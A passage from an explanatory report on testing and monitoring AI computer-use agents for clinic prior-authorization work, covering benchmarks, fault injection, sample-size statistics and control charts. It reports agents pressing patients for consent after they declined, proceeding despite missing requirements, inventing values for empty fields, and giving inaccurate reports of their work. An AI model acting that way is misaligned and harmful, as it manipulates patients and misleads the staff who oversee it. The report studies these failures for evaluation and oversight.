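Clustering also helps explain why Claude Opus 4.6, with Anthropic's tools, passed fewer checks than GPT-5.4 (78.4%) but completed more tasks. The published results by type of check imply that Claude missed about 297 checks in 86 failed tasks, or 3.5 per failed task. GPT-5.4 missed about 245 in 99 failed tasks, or 2.5 per failed task. The clinic would probably prefer fewer failed tasks, even with more missed checks in each, because an insurer may return a request whether one item is missing or four.

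These results by type also imply an overall pass rate of 85.6% for GPT-5.4, higher than the published 82.8%, perhaps because the published figure is an average over tasks. Starting from 85.6%, the calculation would predict 14%, still well below 27%.

Real workflows therefore fail less often than simple multiplication suggests, but agents still need a high pass rate on individual checks. If errors were independent and each task had 12.6 checks, an agent would need to pass 99.6% of checks to complete 95% of tasks. Newer models show the same gap between passing individual checks and completing whole tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria in a set of legal tasks but completed only 16.9% of the tasks in full.

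### Where the agents went wrong

The two best agents were good at finding information and much weaker at acting on it. These are the percentages of checks they passed:

| Type of check | Number of checks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 419 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Transferring documents | 149 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Filling in forms | 292 | 88.9 | 84.9 |
| Writing notes in the record | 515 | 74.3 | 84.4 |
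| Final actions, such as submitting | 200 | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| Clinical or operational judgement | 123 | 61.3 | 77.0 |

Bedi and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.6's runs and found three patterns that accounted for most of the failures. They saw similar patterns in the other models' runs.

Agents often learned too late what information they needed. On the insurer's portal, for instance, the clinic's agent might find that the form requires the date of the patient's last X-ray. The agents rarely went back to the record to look it up, as a person would, and often used up their allowed steps instead.

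The agents also often ignored the harness's actions for downloading and uploading documents, which made it impossible to complete a request that needed the doctor's notes.

The third pattern was forgetting. An agent typically sees only its most recent steps, so the harness let it save notes, but agents often failed to record details they would need later. The clinic could avoid part of this problem by having its harness show the insurance number, billing code and diagnosis at every step.

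Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which agents continue when they should stop. In one task, an equipment order requires a doctor's evaluation from the past six months, but the one in the record is older. The agent should leave the order unsent and note the reason. Many AI systems read the date correctly but continue anyway, and some try to fax the incomplete documents.

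### Guidance, input and training

Agents did better with general guidance about the websites, such as advice to download every document before leaving the patient's record and never to go back halfway through a form. They also generally did better with an accessibility tree than with screenshots. With guidance and the standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks using screenshots and 51.9% using the tree. It completed 36.3% with Anthropic's tools. However, the benchmark's tree gives each control a clean, stable identifier, which real portals seldom do.

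Bedi and colleagues also wrote complete step-by-step instructions to confirm that the tasks were possible. Agents in the standard harness scored above 90% with these instructions, according to Steel.dev, which publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark. The agents could evidently operate the websites, so much of what they lacked was knowledge of the job. A clinic can write down that knowledge for the portals it uses.

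Training can also supply it. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 on recordings of 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35, using the accessibility tree without the general guidance. It completed 14 of the 35, compared with six before training and nine for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement over the untrained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over Claude could be, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points behind to 31 points ahead. The training and test tasks also used the same four websites, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on an unfamiliar insurer's portal.

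Five of the 15 authors work for Kinetic Systems, a company in this business, and the trained model is named after it. The company may benefit from a finding that a model with specialised training works better than a general one.

### Newer scores and missing conditions

Anthropic has since run the benchmark on newer models. In June 2026, Steel.dev listed scores of 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 47.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns that these scores aren't directly comparable with the published leaderboard. Anthropic used its own version of the benchmark, gave the agents a file of instructions for each portal and ran each task once. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the free-text checks, including those on its own work.

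These scores don't show clear progress. The older Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 51.9% with guidance and an accessibility tree, and the best and worst of the four newer scores are only nine tasks apart. Later models may do better, but the healthcare sections of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) don't include the benchmark.

HealthAdminBench also leaves out several difficulties of live portals. Its websites never change, don't require login codes or proof that the visitor is human, and don't end a session while the agent is working. On the other hand, the agents in the benchmark had no one to ask for help, whereas clinic staff could complete some of the requests that an agent can't finish alone.

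### Dense rules, long queues and two organisations

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on 20 simulated healthcare apps. The agents call software functions instead of using a screen, so they can't click the wrong button or overlook a pop-up. The tasks are difficult because the agents must follow a handbook of 1,290 documents covering medical criteria, insurance policies and office procedures, and they can't undo a step once they have submitted it.

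The benchmark has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three areas. In prior authorization, the agent works for the clinic. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and reviews prior authorization requests. In care management, it talks to a simulated patient and writes a care plan. A task counts as completed only if the agent's work passes both a set of automatic checks and a review by an AI judge.

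The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and harness, running every task three times. The table gives percentages for the four best:

| Model | Prior authorization | Insurer's review | Care management | All tasks | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0 | 34.7 | 20.0 | 26.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 24.4 | 10.7 |
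| GPT-5.5 | 29.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 20.9 | 9.3 |

These agents did poorly even without screens to navigate, so better navigation alone wouldn't make the clinic's agent reliable. In 35.4% of the 5,886 failed runs, the main problem was a wrong medical or procedural judgement, often from evidence the agent had seen. In another 23.3%, the agent never took a required final action, and in 13.2% it misread a rule.

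Some agents also pressed patients for consent. In 337 failed runs, a patient declined a care programme and the agent kept rephrasing and widening the offer until the patient said yes. A measure based only on enrolments would count these runs as successes.

The handbook helped in some areas more than others. Removing its chapters on procedures lowered GPT-5.5's score on the insurer's reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%. In prior authorization, the handbook could make the agent check everything and then refuse to submit. A clinic that writes instructions for its agent should therefore test whether a longer version helps.

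#### Twenty-five cases in one session

When the researchers put all 25 tasks in an area into one session, as a clinic might do with a day's list, the average score of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from about 23% to 3.8%. The agents opened many cases, saved partial work and finished few of them. In the sessions that the researchers inspected, the agents had a median of 21 cases open at the same time. Neither agent submitted any authorization requests.

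Limited memory doesn't fully explain this. GPT-5.5 filled its context window and had to condense its history several times in each prior authorization session. Claude Opus 4.7 never had to, but it completed a similar number of cases. The clinic can avoid the problem by having ordinary software manage the list and start a new session for each patient.

#### An agent on each side

In another test, one GPT-5.5 agent worked for the clinic and a second worked for the insurer. On the same 23 tasks, the clinic's agent had succeeded 30.4% of the time when it worked alone. Together, the two agents completed none of them, mostly because the insurer's side never finished the medical director's decision. Some drop was to be expected because both sides now had to pass every check. If each side succeeded independently 30% of the time, both would succeed only about 9% of the time.

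The benchmark has a small sample of 75 tasks and no strong human baseline, and the best score fell from 28.0% to 21.8% with a different AI judge. Several of its authors work for Actava AI, which hosts the benchmark.

### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated runs of the same desktop tasks in OSWorld. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, even though the instruction was the same.

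The researchers examined three possible causes: chance during execution, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan from run to run. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed in all three of its runs. The last two rows start from the clarified instructions:

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
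| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Plan based on earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| Plan revised after more runs | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

#### Chance

A language model normally chooses each word with some randomness. The researchers tried removing this randomness from three smaller models by making them always choose the most likely word. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A model without randomness will also repeat a bad choice every time.

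Even then, results differed between runs. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of individual runs but completed only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. Small differences in the environment, such as a window that opens slightly later, could change the course of an otherwise identical run. In the test with cosmetic changes to the screen, only Claude's decline was statistically significant.

#### Ambiguous instructions

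Clarifying the instructions helped all three models. An instruction like "Request approval for the knee MRI" doesn't specify whether the scan needs contrast dye, whether the request is urgent or which notes to attach, so an agent might guess correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The clinic can include these details in the instruction.

Specific feedback after a failure helped even more, but a clinic would find this harder to copy. The feedback came from an AI model that knew what the benchmark's scoring program required, and real portals have no such program to consult. The researchers also used the scoring program to write the clarified instructions.

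#### Varying plans

Agents can also take different routes to the same goal, some more fragile than others. The researchers compared successful and failed runs of each task and used the lessons to plan the next attempt. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent at first. They suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects didn't show on the screen, so the model that reviewed the runs missed them and gave incomplete advice.

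A fixed plan that the model wrote before trying the task did little to improve consistency. The clinic would probably do better to base its instructions on requests that the insurer has accepted, and to check that those instructions help the model it uses.

#### Are newer models more consistent?

Anthropic reports results from three runs of each model on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and business tasks that agents carry out by calling software functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 26% of the tasks in some runs but not others, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% for Claude Mythos 5. These shares are the percentage of tasks completed at least once minus the percentage completed in all three runs. Part of the difference between models may be chance, because Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and its share was 13%.

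An agent can perform consistently and still fail many tasks. Mythos 5 failed all three attempts on a third of the tasks, though Anthropic says roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published.

### Three weeks of everyday use

All of these results come from tasks that researchers chose or wrote. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead recorded what eight blind people asked an agent to do on their own computers over three weeks. The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications, mostly Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. They used a program that let them instruct the agent and follow its work through a screen reader. Like clinic staff who leave an agent to work alone, they couldn't glance at the screen to see whether it had done the job.

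GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. On another 34%, it got through an average of 68.3% of the required steps before it went wrong. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%.

Many of these commands were much shorter than an MRI request, but the agent still lost track of details. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, it sometimes changed only the font. It missed a requirement in this way in about a fifth of the partly completed commands. In another 18%, the agent stopped too early or didn't recognise that it had finished. In one case, it created a new sheet in Excel and then kept creating more. It also sometimes chose PDF as the save format but never clicked the final "Save" button.

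GPT-5 sometimes made errors in OneNote because it followed a procedure from Word, where the controls are in different places. Relying on familiar procedures contributed to 17% of its failed attempts. An agent that has learned one insurer's portal could make the same mistake on another's.

The study was small, excluded websites and used models that are no longer current. Its success rate also covers only the tasks people chose to delegate. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures. If staff at the clinic likewise quietly stop giving the agent the requests it tends to fail, its success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't improved.

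## Testing an agent before it handles real work

The clinic would like to find its agent's weaknesses before any patient depends on it. But it can't install a separate copy of the portal to test on, because the insurer runs the portal on its own servers. Tests on the live portal can create real records. A request for a real patient could start a real review, and the portal would probably reject an invented patient on the first page. The clinic also can't make the live portal fail on demand to see how the agent responds.

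### Substitutes for the live system

The clinic can combine several substitutes, each with its own blind spots:

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Whether the agent finds the right control | What follows an action that nobody recorded |
| Working replica | Whether the agent completes a whole request, even under faults | Rules that the replica's builder didn't know about |
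| Test portal run by the insurer or its vendor | Whether the insurer's form accepts the agent's entries | Differences between the test portal and the live one |
| EDI test files | Format errors and failures of the tester's own checks | Whether the insurer would pay |
| A fax number the clinic owns | Whether all pages arrive, legible and in order | What the insurer does with them |

Recorded pages take little work to make, and they can come from the insurer's actual portal. But if the agent opens a help page that the person making the recording never visited, the test has no page to display. A replica responds to any action its builder has programmed. HealthAdminBench uses simulated insurer websites, and *UI-CUBE* uses copies of business software that took 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code per application. If a clinic builds a replica without knowing about a new rule for the "Provider number" field,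 the replica won't enforce that rule.

EDI has the best test facilities, but the clinic has to check who sent each reply. Stedi's *Test claims workflow* lets a clinic send a test claim addressed to any insurer, but the 277CA comes from Stedi, not the insurer. Stedi returns an 835 only for claims to its own fictional insurer, and it generates that 835 from the claim. A test file also needs a "T" near the end of its first line. The sample claim for the MRI has a "P" there, for production, so a clearinghouse would treat it as a real bill.

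A file can pass every format check and still fail with a particular insurer. The DOBI Testing Sub-Committee's *Transaction & Code Sets Testing Guide* (2003), from New Jersey, separates compliance testing from end-to-end testing with each partner, and accepts that some organisations will skip end-to-end testing because of cost and time. CMS was stricter when US healthcare moved to the current message version, defining full readiness as having completed end-to-end tests with every trading partner.

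The clinic can also run the agent on the live portal while the harness blocks "Submit". This tests the real pages, but not the confirmation or anything after it. Some portals save drafts as the user types, so the test can still leave drafts in the live system.

### Paired runs with and without a fault

A working replica lets the clinic measure what a particular fault does to its agent:

1. Write down what counts as success. For the MRI, the replica's database should contain exactly one submitted request for the right patient, with the right billing code and notes, and no other record should have changed.
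2. Reset the replica and run the task without a fault.
3. Reset it again and run the same task with one fault, such as a session that expires just before "Submit". Keep the model, instructions and screen size the same.
4. After each run, check the database, not the final screen or the agent's report.
5. Check the log of the program that injects the faults to confirm that the fault occurred.
6. Repeat with many different requests and compare the pairs.

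*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends defining what counts as acceptable recovery before injecting any faults, and starting every repeat of the test from a clean state. It notes that a single successful restart shows only that the agent recovered once.

Step 5 matters because planned faults don't always happen. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), 55 of 450 tests (12.2%) received no fault at all. If an agent fails half the tests that have a fault and passes all the others, counting the fault-free tests would lower its apparent failure rate from 50% to 44%. The fault injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) therefore keeps a separate record of each fault. Some faults in that study can be seen only by comparing the run with the clean run. For example, if a portal silently drops one of two attachments, the run may look normal on its own.

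Suppose the clinic tests 100 different requests and gets these results:

| | Succeeds with the fault | Fails with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the fault | 80 | 12 |
| Fails without the fault | 3 | 5 |

The success rate falls from 92% without the fault to 83% with it. In 85 of the 100 pairs, both runs had the same result. In 12 of the other 15, only the run with the fault failed. In the remaining 3, only the run without it failed, so the agent's results also vary without any fault. If the fault had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the fault probably does cause failures.

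A blank page after the agent clicks "Submit" needs two tests, one where the request is lost and one where only the confirmation is lost. The clinic also has to decide whether the list of requests will be accurate when the agent checks it. *SSCBench* (2026) explains that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but mean different things, because only one of the agents could later have seen evidence of the error. Submitting a duplicate is clearly a mistake if the list already showed the first request, but less clearly so if the list was an hour out of date.

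Some of this testing doesn't need a live model. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fixed the model's proposed actions in advance and measured what happened in the target database when faults occurred. The clinic could test its harness's log and retry rules this way, by replaying one "Submit" through hundreds of crashes. This would show whether the harness prevents duplicates, but it wouldn't test the model's judgement.

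### WAREX: adding faults to existing benchmarks

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) injects faults without changing the agent or the website. It uses a proxy, a program that relays all traffic between the browser and the site. The proxy decrypts each page, can delay it or replace it with an error, and passes the result to the browser. A settings file determines which pages to disrupt and how often. Decryption requires installing a special security certificate on the test machine. The researchers intend the tool for test systems, not live ones.

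They ran agents based on GPT-4o on three benchmarks. *Network errors* meant a ten-second delay and an error page, and *server errors* were the common "500" error. The researchers then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy on, no faults | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
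| Network errors | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network errors, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server errors | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server errors, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

Agents often gave up early. On WebArena, network errors cut the average number of steps from 12.6 to 3.2, as agents declared tasks impossible. The instruction to refresh almost eliminated the loss on WebVoyager but did nothing for network errors on REAL, where the agent completed four of 112 tasks with it and five without. (For server errors on WebVoyager, the paper's text mentions a gain of only 0.25%, which doesn't match the scores in its table.)

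A third fault delayed the scripts that make buttons work. Agents that controlled the browser through a tool called Playwright did noticeably worse when the delay exceeded five seconds, while the agent that used Selenium did worse only beyond 30 seconds. The clinic should therefore test the model together with the harness it will use.

GPT-4o is an old model, and on two of the benchmarks it scored so low without faults that its scores couldn't fall much further. Newer models may recover better, although slow loading and other timing problems still caused the largest losses in RealGUINoise's tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An agent told to refresh can also send a form twice by reloading the page that follows "Submit". These scores don't measure that, so the clinic should count duplicates as well as completed tasks.

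Kara and colleagues also ran the agents without the proxy and found that the proxy itself made runs about 10% slower but didn't reduce success. The clinic needs the same control, because a fault injector that slows every page could cause failures of its own.

### ReliabilityBench: repetition, rewording and faults together

Staff will phrase the same order in different ways, and some orders will arrive when the portal is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests such combinations. It measures $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed when the wording has changed by $\varepsilon$ and faults occur at level $\lambda$. Light rewording swaps synonyms, changes date formats or reorders the request. Stronger rewording adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections, such as "the left knee, sorry, the right". A program checks the stored result, which should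 be the same however the request was worded.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents called software functions instead of using screens. Each combination of settings ran twice, with two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures.

With stronger rewording, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, or from 155 to 141 of 160 runs. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. When faults were added, Reflexion, which has the agent review its failures, lost 10.0% and ReAct lost 7.5%, so reviewing failures didn't make the agent more robust here.

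In a separate test, each type of fault had 80 runs:

| Fault | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 |
| Incomplete responses | 78 |
| A mixture of faults | 77 |
| Refusals because of too many requests | 75 |

Gupta concludes that refusals, known as rate limits, do the most damage. Agents sometimes abandoned a task after a refusal, but only four runs separate the best and worst results, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Gupta also advises expecting 70–80% success in real use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That is a rough guess, because none of the tests involved a production system.

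The design is more useful to the clinic than the scores are, but the number of runs grows quickly. Testing twenty requests in five wordings each, under six faults, with five repeats, takes 3,000 runs. The clinic could test each fault alone first, then combine only those likely to occur together, such as slow pages and expired sessions.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the agent completes 300 test requests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$ and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time satisfies

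$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

The clinic can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is $3/n$:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The clinic would then need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 1%. For rare failures, Gupta suggests that a full evaluation may need more than 10,000 runs.

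A test result applies only to the conditions tested. Testing an agent on 300 requests for knee scans with tidy notes provides no evidence about how it handles shoulder scans or missing documents. Running ten requests 30 times each also provides weaker evidence than running 300 different requests, because an agent that handles a request well once will often do so again.

Ordinary test runs also include too few rare events to show how reliably the agent handles them. If a session expires in 1% of runs, 300 ordinary runs will include about three expiries. Even if the agent handles all three correctly, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The clinic would get a much better estimate by forcing the session to expire in 300 runs, and it could then weight the result by how often sessions expire in practice.

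### UI-CUBE: simple controls and whole workflows

UI-CUBE shows how misleading it could be for the clinic to test the date picker, the drop-down lists and the upload button separately, even though such tests are short and easy to score. UiPath, which sells automation software, published the benchmark in November 2025 and included its own agent in the comparison. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date, and 90 complex ones, such as filing an expense report in a replica of the business program Concur.

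The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three screen sizes. The last column is the completion rate for complex tasks predicted from length alone. People needed 5.6 steps for a simple task and 41.4 for a complex one, so the prediction treats a complex task as about 7.4 simple tasks in a row. For GPT-5, this gives $0.848^{7.4} \approx 30\%$.

| Agent | Simple | Complex | Complex, predicted |
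|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 84.8 | 19.4 | 30 |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0 | 18.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 70.3 | 10.5 | 7 |
| UiPath's agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6 | 11.9 | 6 |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7 | 9.5 | 5 |
| People | 97.9 | 61.2 | 85 |

UiPath's researchers attribute the sharp drop to fundamental limits in how agents remember and plan. But four of the five agents did better on complex tasks than their scores on simple tasks would predict, so task length could account for most of the drop. The researchers recommend breaking complex work into simple steps for agents. This may be good advice, but UiPath has a commercial interest in it because it sells workflow software. UiPath's agent had the three best scores on complex tasks. The published percentages fit a set of 67 complex tasks rather than 90, so some tasks seem to be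 missing from the scores.

People did poorly on the complex tasks partly because they had never used the programs and had to type some answers in a strict computer format. Clinic staff who know the portal would probably do much better than 61%.

Claude completed 89.0% of simple tasks on a screen of 1024 by 768 pixels, but 37.5% on a 4K screen. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, but the clinic should still test at the resolution it will use. The researchers also saw agents fill empty fields with plausible values, so the clinic could leave the insurance number out of a patient's record and check that the agent doesn't make one up.

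### When a test marks good work as a failure

A test's verdict can be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models examined all the runs, and two groups of people examined 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The reviewers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those cases the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected its work, and in the other seven the task was impossible.

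| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Good work rejected | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One OSWorld task depended on the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into broken search engines and checks that visitors were human. WebArena's scoring errors came from comparing answers with a fixed text.

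WorkArena's checker inspects records stored in the business program ServiceNow. The reviewers confirmed 23 of the 24 verdicts and couldn't settle the other from the saved evidence. This supports checking the database, but by the calculation above, 23 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

The reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer, so the 15.3% is an estimate. Without the screenshots, one AI model found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. The clinic should therefore save screenshots of its test runs.

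The problem also affects tests of current models. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reports that experts studied failed runs by GPT-6 Astra and found correct results that the graders had rejected. A clinic that doesn't look for such errors might spend a week trying to fix an agent when the fault is in the clinic's replica.

### When a test passes bad work

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their audit doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. Undeserved passes are more dangerous for the clinic than undeserved failures, because they could lead it to use an unreliable agent.

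A program that checks an agent's work can be too lenient. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the OSWorld benchmark and found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. One task asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet at 260%, but the checker requires only that the zoom decrease, so it would accept a zoom level of 10%, which is unreadable. Similarly, a checker that looks only for a submitted MRI request would accept a request for the wrong knee.

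AI judges that read screenshots make this mistake too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compares judges with human verdicts on two sets of web tasks. WebVoyager's judge passed 45% of the failed runs in one set and 60% in the other. Upgrading its model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered these rates to 10% and 28%, but raised the share of successful runs it rejected in the first set from 24% to 44%. The researchers' own judge, which looks for the most relevant screenshots for each requirement, passed only 1% and 8% of failed runs, though it rejected nearly a third of successful ones. In a final check before real work, rejecting a successful run is probably better than passing a failed one.

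Human verdicts are also imperfect. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that people had labelled successful for another benchmark and judged eight of them failures under their own guidelines.

An agent can also get the right answer in a way that wouldn't work again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited five agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark of professional tasks. When they reran the benchmark's own graders on the saved files, two to nine of each model's recorded passes came out as failures. They also checked whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether its report was accurate and whether five repeated runs gave similar scores. Only 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions. The standard is strict, and a pass also fell short if they couldn't rerun its grader. On Terminal-Bench, a set of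 command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes by five agents, some of them newer, met all four conditions. The most common problem there was a different result in at least one of the five runs.

Undetected failures also weaken the sample-size calculation. If a checker passes 45% of failed runs, 300 runs without a recorded failure show only that the true failure rate is below about 1.8%, rather than below 1%.

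The clinic can test its checker before it tests the agent. It can put known mistakes into the replica's database, such as a duplicate request, a draft that nobody submitted or another patient's notes, and confirm that the checker rejects each one. It should also include correct records that look unusual, such as one with the notes split into two files, and confirm that they pass. After the agent's runs, someone can review a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

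## Monitoring an agent in operation

An agent that passed every test in March can start failing in April because an insurer has changed its portal without notice. If a clinic uses 15 portals and each changes in some relevant way twice a year, one of them will change about every 12 days. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey, reports that newer AI models can also break working agents, so some teams keep old models running alongside new ones.

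Silna, a company that submits prior authorization requests for care providers, reports in its undated *Beyond the Agent* that AI agents handle nearly 50% of these requests. An earlier Silna post, Prasad and Campbell's *Autonomous Browser Agents in the Enterprise*, explains that the portals have no test versions, so the company introduces changes on a share of its live work and watches the results.

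### Layers of monitoring

No single check catches every kind of failure, so the clinic needs several:

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled trial runs | Failed logins, missing buttons, new pages | Anything that happens after "Submit" |
| Page comparison | New fields, labels, options and notices | New rules behind an unchanged page |
| Checks after each step | A failed upload, the wrong patient's record | Wrong values that look right on the screen |
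| Counts of steps, repeats and handovers | Agents that are stuck | Quick, confident mistakes |
| Reconciliation | Missing replies and unusual refusals | Errors that the insurer never notices |
| Human review of a random sample | Poor judgement and problems nobody expected | Most rare errors |

The clinic could do a *trial run* on each portal at six in the morning by repeating the earlier test, with "Submit" blocked, on a real order that is waiting. If the run fails on a portal, the clinic can hold that portal's work before the day's queue starts. To develop its first portal agent, Silna built a similar system that runs through submissions without filing them.

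The same run can supply the *page comparison*. The harness saves a screenshot and a list of the form's fields, options and help text, then compares both with the last version that staff approved. The list can show a new option inside a closed drop-down menu, and the screenshot can show a notice the insurer published as an image. Before comparing, the harness has to mask patient details and rotating banners, which would otherwise produce a difference every day.

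Silna checks the agent's work after each step by giving a second model a fresh screenshot and the page structure. This model judges whether the screen matches what the agent was trying to do, and its answer goes into the agent's next prompt. Silna doesn't publish error rates for this check. Fixed rules can also help. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks its log against them. On 424 recorded customer-service runs, the tool found violations that a score based only on the outcome would miss. The clinic might use such a rule to check that the agent always attaches the notes before it submits.

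Counting an agent's actions is the least resource-intensive layer of monitoring. Prasad and Campbell describe a "smoothness" score that falls when an agent backtracks or retries. Runs with low scores go to a person even if the agent reports success, and every run has a limit of 50 steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also recommends alerts for repeated failed steps and unusual sequences of actions. These counts would expose an agent stuck on an unfamiliar page, but probably not one that invents a value for an empty field, which *UI-CUBE* lists among agents' errors.

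### A control chart for daily failures

Some tasks fail every day, so the clinic needs to distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in the failure rate. A control chart plots the daily rate against a limit that ordinary variation rarely exceeds.

Suppose a group of clinics gives its agent 200 tasks a day, and 4% normally end in an error or without a confirmation number. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

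$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{200}} \approx 1.39\%.$$

An alarm limit three standard deviations above the normal failure rate is $4\% + 3 \times 1.39\% \approx 8.2\%$, or 16.3 failures, so the alarm goes off at 17 failures in a day. Chance alone would trigger it on about one day in 330.

The chart detects large changes much faster than small ones. If the failure rate doubles to 8%, the alarm has a 43% chance of going off each day and will usually do so within a few days. If the rate rises to 6%, the daily chance is only about 9%, and the average wait is 11 days.

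A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner than the daily chart. Each day, the clinic adds the number of failures minus 10 to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With the normal eight failures a day, the total stays near zero. With 12 a day, it grows by about two a day. An alarm set to go off when the total reaches 10 would then do so after five or six days on average, with roughly as few false alarms as the daily chart.

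A single chart for all portals can hide the complete failure of a small one. If a portal receives eight of the 200 tasks and all eight fail, the expected total is about 16 failures, just under the limit. The clinic should also chart each portal separately. The three-standard-deviation rule is unreliable for such small numbers. With eight tasks, it would set the alarm at two failures, a level reached by chance on about one day in 26. An alarm at three failures has about the same false-alarm rate as the main chart.

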